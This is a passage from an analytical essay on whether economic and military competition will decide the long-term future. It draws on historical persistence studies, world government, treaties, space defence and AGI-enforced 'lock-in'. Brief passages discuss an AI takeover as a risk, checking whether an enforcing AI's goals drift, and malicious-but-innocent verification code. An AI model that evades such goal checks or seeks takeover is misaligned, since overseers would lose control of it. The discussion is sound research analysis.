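Japan is supposedly the great exception, a country that chose to give up a decisive military advantage. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese abandoned guns after 1637 and did without them until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

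Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains why Japanese historians reject this story. In one mountain district, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the district had 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. The Sword Hunt of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all weapons, but officials mainly enforced it against carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior.

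The Japanese largely gave up shooting at each other. In 1610 the shogunate, the military government that had ended a century of civil war, threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to fire on each other. Even in uprisings, villagers usually fired guns only as signals.

The standard story of guns in Tokugawa Japan is right that they stopped improving. The shogunate restricted gunmaking, orders fell once the wars were over, and Japan went on using matchlocks long after it first saw the more advanced flintlock in 1643. Japan could keep its old weapons because the shogunate was stronger than any lord at home and no foreign rival was close enough to take advantage. Perry's arrival ended that safety from foreign rivals, and Japan survived by changing its military technology. By 1873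 it also had a new government and a conscript army.

Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to a much later event, the Allied occupation. In 1945 the occupation ordered Japan to disarm its civilians as well as its army, over the Japanese government's objections. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected almost 900,000 swords and nearly 400,000 rifles. A ban on civilian weapons followed that June, with exceptions for hunting guns and artistic swords. Japan kept the ban when it regained independence in 1952, and has kept it in substance ever since. A foreign army's decision, made for reasons that soon disappeared, has therefore shaped the country's laws for some eighty years. The occupation created a new rule rather than restoring an old custom, and later governments had little reason to undo it.

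### Armies and citizens

Dafoe (2015) offers one explanation for why Japan's restraint lasted two centuries and then ended suddenly. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that people may be free for a while to make uncompetitive choices locally, but economic and military competition still limits what can happen on a large scale.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), in *Anarchy as Architect*, apply this idea to the way states treat their citizens. They argue that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Farming fits the argument because it fed larger armies and produced grain stores that rulers could tax.

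Military competition can also lead states to expand people's rights. In 1918, at the end of a war fought with millions of conscripts, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men who had served in the war if they were at least 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. A state that needs huge numbers of willing soldiers has a reason to treat them well. If so, technology that lets a state fight without them is dangerous because it removes that reason.

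It is much less clear how strongly competition determines a state's institutions. Schaeffer, who heard MacInnes speak at the 2025 workshop, couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". In their *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the organisers claimed only that competitive pressure "sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly". That is hard to deny, but it gives little support to the strong claim, which requires competition to force the same treatment of citizens on nearly every state that survives.

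Heldring (2025) argues in *Historical Government* that early governments were diverse and sometimes brought order and prosperity. Later ones innovated and often collapsed, rather than evolving steadily towards the modern bureaucratic state. Frequent collapse can be a sign of fierce competition, but it also interrupts heredity, because a state that falls apart may pass on few of the institutions that helped it grow.

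### Islanders, believers and founders

Some hunter-gatherers escaped the pressure to farm because nobody could reach them. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, whom the sea protected until navigation improved. He compares their isolation to a strong defensive advantage, since they could ignore more competitive societies without losing their land.

Isolation protected the Great Andamanese only until the British founded a lasting penal colony on their islands in 1858. Disease and violence then reduced them from several thousand people to a few dozen. On North Sentinel Island, a small group still lives by hunting and gathering and drives off visitors. Outsiders now have the boats to reach the island, but the group survives because the Indian government forbids anyone to approach. Competition would probably have ended this way of life long ago, and its survival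 now depends on the choice of a far stronger state.

Religions have lasted without any such barrier. Assadi points out that many of their features, like those of some political constitutions, have endured for centuries without being obviously the most competitive. One explanation is that these features are passed on faithfully, because a sacred text gives each generation the same words and parents teach their children that changing them is wrong. Another is that members gain from belonging to the same group as their neighbours, so each has a reason to stay as long as the others do.

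The rise of Islam shows how much an early event can change and how hard it is to foresee. Assadi asks the reader to imagine someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever rule both the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, but by about 750 an Islamic state had taken most of the region, and most people there are Muslims today. The effect on values has lasted 1,400 years, so it passes MacAskill's test of persistence, but it would have failed his test of predictability in 600 because a forecaster then had no reason to expect it.

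The founders of the United States tried to predict their influence. In 1787 John Adams wrote that the country's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that it was therefore vital to begin correctly. Those institutions have lasted nearly two and a half centuries, which is consistent with his prediction but too short a time to confirm it.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

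Slavery was common in large societies for thousands of years, and is now illegal almost everywhere. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that economic competition might not have ended it without the abolitionists, in which case they changed much more than the date. Their campaign grew from a small number of Quakers in the eighteenth century. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who thinks the campaign's success in Britain depended on unusual circumstances, including the political crisis that followed the American Revolution. The Netherlands was also rich and commercial, but it had little popular movement against slavery and kept it in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

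The economic explanation for slavery's decline goes back to Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industry grew more important. Evsey Domar (1970) proposed a more general mechanism. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high wages, so landowners gain a lot from forcing people to work. As the population grows, wages fall and coercion becomes hardly worth its cost. On this view, slavery would have faded as countries became more densely populated.

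The timing of abolition fits poorly with Williams's explanation. Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still valuable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated that this cost nearly 2% of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort. In the American South, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman (1974) estimated that slave agriculture was 35% more efficient than northern family farming, in the narrow sense of output for a given amount of land, labour and capital. Critics dispute that figure, but few economic historians now think that slavery there was about to collapse under its own costs in 1860.

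Industry was not clearly incompatible with slavery either. The Tredegar ironworks in Richmond, Virginia, relied heavily on enslaved workers, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on an enormous scale. Abolition could also be reversed. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it for good in 1848.

All this makes it hard to believe that competition forced abolition in the nineteenth century. It doesn't show that slavery would have lasted another thousand years, because Domar's mechanism and later technology might still have made it unprofitable. Independent cases would help settle the question, as they do for farming. But the Atlantic abolitions came close together and influenced one another, and British warships helped spread them, so they are closer to a single case than to twenty independent ones.

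The episode does show that a leading power can accept a large competitive disadvantage for a moral aim. Britain spent nearly 2% of its income on the effort each year and remained the world's strongest naval power throughout. Competition may have worked against such generosity, but too weakly to end Britain's naval lead within sixty years.

### Towns that come back

Economists have studied lasting effects more systematically in places, which are easier to count than movements. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether the bombing of Japan in the Second World War permanently changed the relative sizes of its cities. American bombers attacked 66 cities and destroyed almost half of the buildings in them. Other cities escaped, so the bombing resembles a huge random disturbance.

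Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 114 Japanese cities before and after 1947. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of wartime population change that the bombing caused. The coefficient linking a city's relative loss to its later growth would be zero if cities never recovered and −1 if they recovered completely. They found a value close to −1. The typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its old trend by around 1975.

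Japan's bombed cities may have recovered because geography determines a single end state, or because people expected them to recover. The bombs left harbours, roads and land titles, and survivors knew where everyone else would be returning to. If expectations drove the recovery, there may be several possible patterns of cities, and the bombing was too brief a shock to move Japan from the existing pattern to another.

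Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found that towns in the eastern United States persisted after their original advantages had gone. A line of rapids there marks where rivers drop from the hills to the coastal plain. Boats had to unload at the rapids, so traders settled there, in places such as Richmond, and mills later used the falling water. Canals, railways and steam power made both advantages obsolete. In 2000, the places where rivers cross the line were still much more densely populated than other places along the same rivers and along the same line. They had not declined relative to their surroundings in the century or more since their advantages disappeared.

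Michaels and Rauch (2018), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, studied a much longer shock. When the Western Roman Empire collapsed, town life nearly ended in Britain but continued on a smaller scale in France. Medieval French towns mostly grew up on Roman sites, while British ones more often appeared in new places with better access to the sea. In recent times, 16 of the 20 largest French cities were on or near Roman town sites, compared with only two of the 20 largest in Britain. The interruption in Britain lasted so long that people stopped expecting others to return to the old sites. French towns stayed in places that had suited transport by Roman road, even after water transport became more important.

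All three studies concern places, and none provides direct evidence about whether agents or values last. A city can keep its site and its rank while its inhabitants, rulers and religion change. Japan's cities had regained their old relative sizes by the early 1960s, but the constitution that took effect under the occupation in 1947 was still unamended in 2025.

### Values from a tool few people still use

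The plough offers more direct evidence about values. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that using the plough led societies to see the home as a woman's proper place. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so it gave men an advantage in the fields that farming with a hoe did not.

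"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" uses records of how more than 1,200 ethnic groups traditionally farmed to estimate what share of each country's present population descends from plough users. After allowing for differences such as income and climate, women's participation in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone descended from plough users than in countries where no one did. Women in the first group of countries also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament.

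The land or laws of plough countries might still have caused that by keeping women at home. So the researchers also looked at the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market. Among them, daughters of parents from plough-using cultures were less likely to work. This suggests that families carry the values with them, which makes this study the most relevant of these to what lasts.

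Competition may have favoured the plough, but probably nobody adopted it for its effect on women's roles. Values about those roles spread with it and remained in families that hadn't used a plough for generations. A present-day choice of technology could have similar side effects, but a planner would have to foresee them to use them deliberately, and no Bronze Age farmer could have done so. The lasting effect is also a difference between groups rather than a fixed way of life, since the level of women's employment has changed enormously in the past century, in plough countries and elsewhere.

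In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that local hatreds can also last for centuries. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in German towns where Jews had been murdered during the Black Death of 1348–50, and the Nazi party won more votes there. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This suggests that local values last longer where there is less contact with outsiders, though contact may weaken them by bringing in newcomers and new ideas rather than because hatred is a competitive disadvantage.

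### When neighbouring places look alike

Many findings that link modern outcomes to the distant past of the same places may be partly spurious. In *Understanding Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 such studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

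The problem is that neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything. Suppose a study covers 200 districts, in ten regions of 20, and an ancient kingdom either ruled a whole region or none of it. If unexplained differences in modern income have a correlation of 0.5 between districts in the same region, the true variance of the estimated effect is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

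1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

The t-statistic, which divides an estimate by its standard error, is therefore too large by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. A value of 5, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries, should be about 1.5, which chance would produce roughly once in eight. The study's 200 districts provide not much more information than ten regions would.

Kelly (2021) proposed comparing each historical variable with artificial noise that has the same spatial pattern. If the location of an ancient kingdom, for example, predicts modern income no better than the noise does, the result isn't evidence that the kingdom had a lasting effect. Few of the twenty studies he tested did substantially better than the noise.

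One reply is that empires and religions spread over neighbouring areas, so a method that removes every broad spatial pattern may remove real effects along with false ones. An effect that disappears under Kelly's checks is unproven but may still be real. Another reply is that the better studies don't rely on comparing one map with another. Voth defended the field and its methods in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021), but he later helped write software that lets researchers test for the problem. The software uses methods from Müller and Watson (2024), who showed how strongly trending spatial data can produce convincing but spurious results.

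By 2025 the debate was largely about which correction to use and which findings survive it. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2025) again argue that unusually large t-statistics in this field may reflect spurious correlation, and they offer a new regression procedure and two diagnostic tests. It is too early to accept or dismiss the field as a whole.

The criticism doesn't affect every study equally. Davis and Weinstein measured how cities changed after a sudden shock, so their result depends less on fixed similarities between neighbours. Bleakley and Lin compared river crossings with nearby places. Michaels and Rauch compared hundreds of towns, but in only two countries, so any other difference between Britain and France could in principle explain their result. The country comparisons in the plough study are the most vulnerable to the criticism, because traditional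 plough users were concentrated in Europe, Asia and North Africa. Studying immigrants' children removes the effect of where people now live, but their parents' countries of origin are still clustered geographically.

### Short records and missing failures

Even a reliable finding of persistence over 500 years would be little evidence of persistence over a million years. Five hundred years is about 20 human generations. In that time, a group with a 1% advantage per generation would grow from 10% of a population to only 12%. It would eventually take over, but a historian looking at the first 500 years would see two groups coexisting and might conclude that selection had no effect. Slavery ended less than eight generations ago in much of the Americas. Farming has still not completely replaced hunting and gathering after about 10,000 years.

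Historians also find lasting effects more easily than effects that vanished. Suppose 1,000 medieval towns each adopted a peculiar custom, and each custom had a 1% chance of surviving to the present. About ten would survive, and scholars could trace each to the Middle Ages. They would have ten true examples of persistence and no record of the 990 or so customs that died out. Journals may add to this bias if they prefer to publish surprising connections over findings of no connection.

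It is safer to start with the past and follow everything forward. Davis and Weinstein did this by following every city in their sample, whatever became of it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton did something similar for constitutions adopted by countries since 1789, including those that failed. They estimated that about half end within 18 years and about 19% last 50. If all constitutions faced the same constant risk, and half ended within 18 years, about 15% would last 50, so the survivors seem only slightly more durable than the rest. At that constant risk, the chance of lasting as long as the American constitution has would be about one in 9,000. Adams may have helped design unusually durable institutions, or he may have been lucky, but someone drafting a constitution today should expect it to be gone within a generation.

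## Judging whether competition could be halted or held off

Competition determines the far future only if it goes on for long enough, however strongly it favours some agents over others. Assadi describes three conditions that might stop it or make it harmless. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Without a world government, the major powers could agree to give them up, an arrangement Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. And if defence became much easier than attack, each society could ignore its rivals' methods and still keep its territory.

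None of these conditions guarantees that people will choose their future. A world government, for example, might leave competition alone or collapse after a few centuries. Assadi claims that if all three fail, it is hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future.

### One government for everyone

Assadi defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force wherever humans or their successors live, including other planets. Societies have long been moving in this direction, from bands of relatives to farming towns, then to empires, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a million years of world government would cover less than 1% of the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth should remain habitable.

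A world government could form by consent. Countries with very different cultures already have similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a global elite that might eventually govern. But today's global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has no army. It helps countries build civilian reactors and withholds that help from those it catches seeking a bomb.

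Conquest is the other way competition could be halted. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. A 76% share might still be enough to conquer the world, and AI that improved itself could cause a much sharper acceleration. But several countries might accelerate at almost the same time and leave the balance of power unchanged. Nuclear weapons also let a country with a small economy deter one with a large economy, so a conqueror might need a breakthrough such as reliable missile defence.

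### Agreements without a ruler

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to stop overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day. They also caught cheats themselves. Countries have occasionally managed something similar, as when they agreed to limit CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

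Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war to explain why agreements often fail even when everyone would benefit. Suppose two states are quarrelling over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If both know that the stronger state would win 60% of the time, it expects to gain 50 by fighting and its rival expects 30. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if each has private reasons to think it would win 75% of the time, each insists on at least 65, and no deal is possible. Even when they agree about the odds, the weaker state may refuse to hand over 60% of the territory because its rival could use the gain to demand the rest.

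Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography might let a state prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing where its missiles are. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or build robots together to enforce it. But they would have to trust the machinery. In 2015, entrants to the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards malicious code that looks innocent, had to write a program to check nuclear warheads during disarmament. A state could make the winning program accept an object with hardly any fissile material, and so take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

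Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and rewrite themselves to keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

Greater wealth might make agreement easier by giving people less to fight for. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A successful attack would double her wealth, and a failed one would leave her at bare subsistence, which counts as zero satisfaction. A ruler with twice the subsistence level of wealth gains from attacking if her chance of winning is more than 50%. One with a hundred times the subsistence level needs a chance of more than 87%. But this depends on human psychology, and our successors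 may value wealth differently. An agent that valued every extra unit of wealth equally, as a "locust" might, would still attack at slightly better than even odds however rich it was.

Agreement would also be easier if people's values converged. Better social science might settle political disputes that are really about facts. Moral questions may have right answers that careful people eventually find, or people may come to share similar values after enough reflection. Assadi treats these as possibilities and doesn't rely on any of them.

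### Holding territory in space

Defence has sometimes had the advantage on Earth, but never permanently. Attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches, and ships ended the protection the sea had given the Andaman Islanders. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that space could be different. If star systems are much easier to hold than to take, and remain so once technology has stopped improving, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also carry separate groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach.

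Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) includes the argument that defence is dominant in space because invaders have to slow down. Their home galaxy can help to launch them, but they must carry their own fuel for braking, which makes them much heavier to launch. For example, a ship that travels at half the speed of light and brakes by firing exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light must set out with 243 tonnes for every tonne that comes to rest. At 80% of the speed of light, it needs about 59,000 tonnes.

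Peaceful settlers also have to slow down when they arrive, but they need to land only a small seed in an empty galaxy, while an invader has to stop an army in front of defenders who may have a whole galaxy's resources. But destroying a settlement may be much easier than capturing it, because a missile that crashes into its target doesn't need to slow down. Defence could therefore be strong against rivals who want territory but weak against those willing to destroy it or threaten to.

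Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons and in moving, supplying and tracking spacecraft favour the attacker. The paper concerns military operations with current technology, so it is weak evidence about war between galaxies. But the attacker's advantage could affect who reaches other galaxies, because a power that controlled the space around Earth could decide who could leave.

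If territory is easy to defend, the original division of space also becomes extremely important. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. If groups could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at that moment could keep nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest, and a system meant to be fair might rest on a mistaken idea of fairness. The defenders' advantage would then preserve the results of earlier competition, including any advantage that ruthless groups had gained before settlement began.

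### Putting a lower bound on the risk

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi leaves readers to supply their own numbers. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 gets a product of 0.245, so she should think an evolutionary future at least 24.5% likely. To bring this bound below 1%, she could put each probability at about 0.2, which means being about 80% confident in each condition even if the earlier ones had failed. She could also be almost certain of one condition. If she were 98% sure of a world government and kept her other estimates, the bound would be 0.7%.

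The word "given" matters because the conditions are related. Strong defences make world conquest harder, so they are more likely in cases where no world government forms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defence has a strong advantage. If it does, a world government has a 10% chance of forming, and if it doesn't, a 50% chance. The overall chance of no world government is still 70%. But if none forms, the chance that defence lacks a strong advantage drops from 50% to about 36%. If coordination is equally likely whether or not defence has a strong advantage, the bound falls from about 25% to about 18%.

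The bound also depends on an evolutionary future being inevitable when all three conditions fail, which may be false. If selection on values is weak, or if patient agents compete in the same way whatever they want, rivals could keep competing and still get much of what they would have chosen. Someone who thinks an evolutionary future is only 60% likely when all three fail would reduce the 25% bound to 15%.

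On the other hand, the true probability may be well above the bound, because a world government or a treaty might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi also ignores alien civilisations, although every meeting with one would raise the problem again. Extinction or an AI takeover could also happen first, and a 10% chance of that would lower the 25% bound to about 22%.

### How a halt could be made to last

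If competition resumed after a thousand years, the halt might only have delayed its effects. Past rulers couldn't prevent competition from resuming because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't rely on institutions to carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove all these limits.

MacAskill takes his main mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any work a human can. Suppose a single dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and makes every military and police robot obey that AGI. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts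 of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Stored copies could make accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and someone replaces the lost ones every January. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. Over a billion years, the total risk is about one in 100 billion. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, so the main danger is anything that could affect every copy at once, such as a war or a disloyal guard.

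This method doesn't require a world government. Two rival powers could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's robots would obey. It could therefore make any of Assadi's three conditions more durable, including a defensive advantage, since a secure country could preserve its own constitution even if its neighbours didn't preserve theirs.

Rulers might also live much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with the ability to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might last forever.

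Even if rulers died, they might be able to design the next generation. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely supported him would not need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if most parents chose children who shared their moral views. MacAskill worries that this could end moral progress, which may depend on new generations disagreeing with older ones. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious believer might make her faith immune to evidence.

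All these arrangements would be more stable once society had discovered nearly everything it could, a point MacAskill calls technological maturity. No new weapon or method of production would then upset the existing order, and advanced AI could predict most natural disasters and help people manage them.

One objection is that nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but friction stops a roulette ball, and nobody knows whether technological maturity would have a similar effect on societies. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admits in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

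### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government could become permanent without knowing at the start how to last forever. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold on to power for ten years. In that time they find a way to make another 20 years very likely, and in those 20 years they find a way to secure another 40. If this continues, their rule becomes permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

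How well this works depends on how the chance of failure changes over time. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of falling during each stage. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If the risk were 10% in every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. But even with the doubling stages, its chance of survival drops to 12% after twenty stages, or about ten million years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually.

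To have a real chance of lasting forever, the government must also make each stage safer than the last. If the risk of failure halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. For the argument to hold, then, rulers must solve the problem of staying in power faster than new threats appear. Better surveillance and AI advice might allow this, but a single unforeseen threat could still bring the government down.

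Many rulers would probably try to halt competition. MacAskill points out that power is useful for almost any goal, and that even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist takeover. People have often tried to make a belief permanent by force. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

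### Selection under a permanent ruler

Hanson doubts that any government could end selection merely by ruling everyone. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection would then favour whoever pleased the rulers. To end selection, a strong government over the whole of civilisation would have to stop or drastically slow the changes that selection acts on.

An evolutionary psychologist makes a similar argument about tyranny in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Over thousands of generations, any inherited trait that helped people resist or exploit the regime would spread. The ruling family would change too. A dictator's children inherit a random half of his genes and may choose their partners badly, so dynasties seldom keep their founders' qualities for more than a few generations.

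Commenters replied that a regime could interfere with evolution by altering people's genes to make them obedient, or by sterilising everyone and deciding which children to create. One of them noted that bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, even though a cell that escapes control and becomes cancerous multiplies faster at first. Cancer kills many animals, but multicellular life as a whole hasn't become harder to maintain.

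The psychologist doubted that rulers would have a reason to do any of this. If they wanted useful work, they could automate it and wouldn't need a population of obedient humans. The danger would then be extinction rather than endless oppression. This is a good reply to some stories about tyranny, but it doesn't show that competition must continue, because a civilisation made entirely of machines with fixed goals could halt selection just as well, and perhaps more easily.

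Exact copying changes the argument most. Selection on values requires agents' values to differ. If every official is an exact copy of the same mind, the covariance between values and success in the Price equation is zero, however many generations of copies there are. Exact copying also removes the random changes that make a dynasty's values drift.

The psychologist answers that a regime run by AI faces a dilemma. If its values never change, it will be "static and brittle", and the people it oppresses will eventually find a way around it, as gazelles would escape a cheetah that couldn't adapt. If it can adapt, its goals will change over the millennia, so the regime won't be permanent in any meaningful sense.

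But an agent can change its methods without changing its goals, just as a chess player can learn new openings for decades and still want to win. An AI could also develop a new countermeasure in hours, whereas its human subjects would need generations to evolve a way around the old one. It is harder to tell whether an AI can learn without its goals changing. If the goals were stored in a separate file, the regime could lock that file and let the rest of the system learn. But in a neural network, goals and skills may be spread across the same connections. If so, the regime would have to test the AI for changes in its goals, and the tests might miss some.

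### Selection at every level

More generally, Carlsmith questions whether anyone could stop selection at every level where it could act, including governments, companies, ideas and the parts of a single mind, and what stopping it would even mean. For example, a world government might ban rival armies but leave its own departments competing for funds. The departments best at winning funds would grow, and their staff might come to value growth for its own sake. The government would then change from within, even without rivals.

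Preventing competition from deciding the future might not require stopping all selection. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would make the problem easier, but said we would first have to examine all the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. The ban would also be hard to enforce because selection pressure is gradual. Someone who wants power slightly more than her colleagues do isn't a locust, and a rule strict enough to exclude her would be too broad, since it would probably exclude most politicians as well.

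Even a partial halt could make a large difference. A government that couldn't stop selection within its departments might still halve its speed, so that effects that would have lasted a thousand years would last two thousand. And if the government only had to restrain dangerous agents until they could no longer seize the resources that others had settled, slow selection within its departments might not matter.

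### Decay and outsiders

Hanson's second objection is that a civilisation which stopped evolving might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares global government with other systems that get worse as they age. As programmers add features to a large software system, its parts become so entangled that every change is hard to make, and eventually someone has to start again. Legal codes become more complicated in much the same way. Older companies grow more slowly, and industries with only a few firms tend to innovate less. Competition normally replaces such systems with new ones, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

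Premodern states also seem to have become more fragile with age. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. But nearly all these states had neighbours that could attack them, so we can't infer from this how a state without neighbours would age.

Decay isn't inevitable. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified, and a government with perfect records could go back to an earlier version of itself. Hanson himself asks whether simple, modular institutions might avoid the problem. Much of the decay in software also comes from adapting it to new machines and new customers. A society whose technology had stopped changing would have less need to adapt, unless it kept encountering surprises.

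Aliens would be one such surprise. Hanson thinks a halt could last only until our civilisation met others that were still expanding. Carlsmith agrees that a civilisation that had given up competing would probably lose to aliens that had spent billions of years maximising their power. But he doesn't expect to meet any, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare. MacAskill is less reassuring, since he guesses there is a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. If defence took few resources, that would help against aliens as well, because a civilisation could keep what it held without matching their growth.

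### What control could cost

The most obvious danger of a permanent halt is permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian regimes last only if they can find successors who still believe in the system. To keep up with freer countries, they have to let future leaders learn about the outside world, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith. Competition between states thus helps limit tyranny. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare it with or keep up with. Caplan later pointed out that such a regime could avoid all change, which is much easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten it.

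People also couldn't leave a world government. Ilya Somin argues in a paper for the Cato Institute that this would remove a protection against bad governments, the ability to "vote with your feet." MacAskill adds that those most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths. A bad ruler could therefore produce a much worse future than an average person would.

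In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that a world government with no external enemies could preserve itself even if it did harm, though he expects it to promise more than it could deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he later says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a government that works very well but has the wrong goals. People at least have a chance to escape an incompetent government. If a capable government had fixed the moral views of almost any past century, it would probably have preserved slavery.

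A kinder government could also do harm by preventing experiments. Carlsmith lists stagnation, incompetence and sameness among the risks, and compares a civilisation that suppresses every potential rival to a monopoly or a medieval guild. Such a civilisation might have to restrict who could have children, settle space or develop new technology in order to exclude dangerous values.

Whether these risks are worth taking depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. In an invented example, a well-governed halt is worth 100, a permanent tyranny −50, and a future of unrestrained competition 20. Halting competition is then the better bet if the chance of governing well is above 47%. But if defence in space is so easy that competition would leave a future worth 80, the chance has to be above 87%. The case for control is therefore much weaker if peaceful societies can protect themselves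 without it.

Assadi also doubts that trying to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve much. The problem's tractability is how much the best reasonable effort would lower the risk, compared with no effort. The risk looks largest on theories in which human decisions have little influence, and on those theories an effort would probably fail. For example, there might be a 50% chance that nobody can prevent an evolutionary future, and otherwise a 30% risk that a serious effort would reduce to 20%. The effort would then lower the overall risk only from 65% to 60%.

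Five points could still be worth a great deal if the stakes are high enough and the effort doesn't create a worse danger. Assadi thinks promoting cooperation between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government. Treaties can restrict particular weapons or technologies while leaving countries free to differ in other ways, and most let their members withdraw. They are therefore less likely than a world government to be used to impose permanent tyranny, but also less likely to hold off competition for a million years.

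## Combining the estimates for a particular choice

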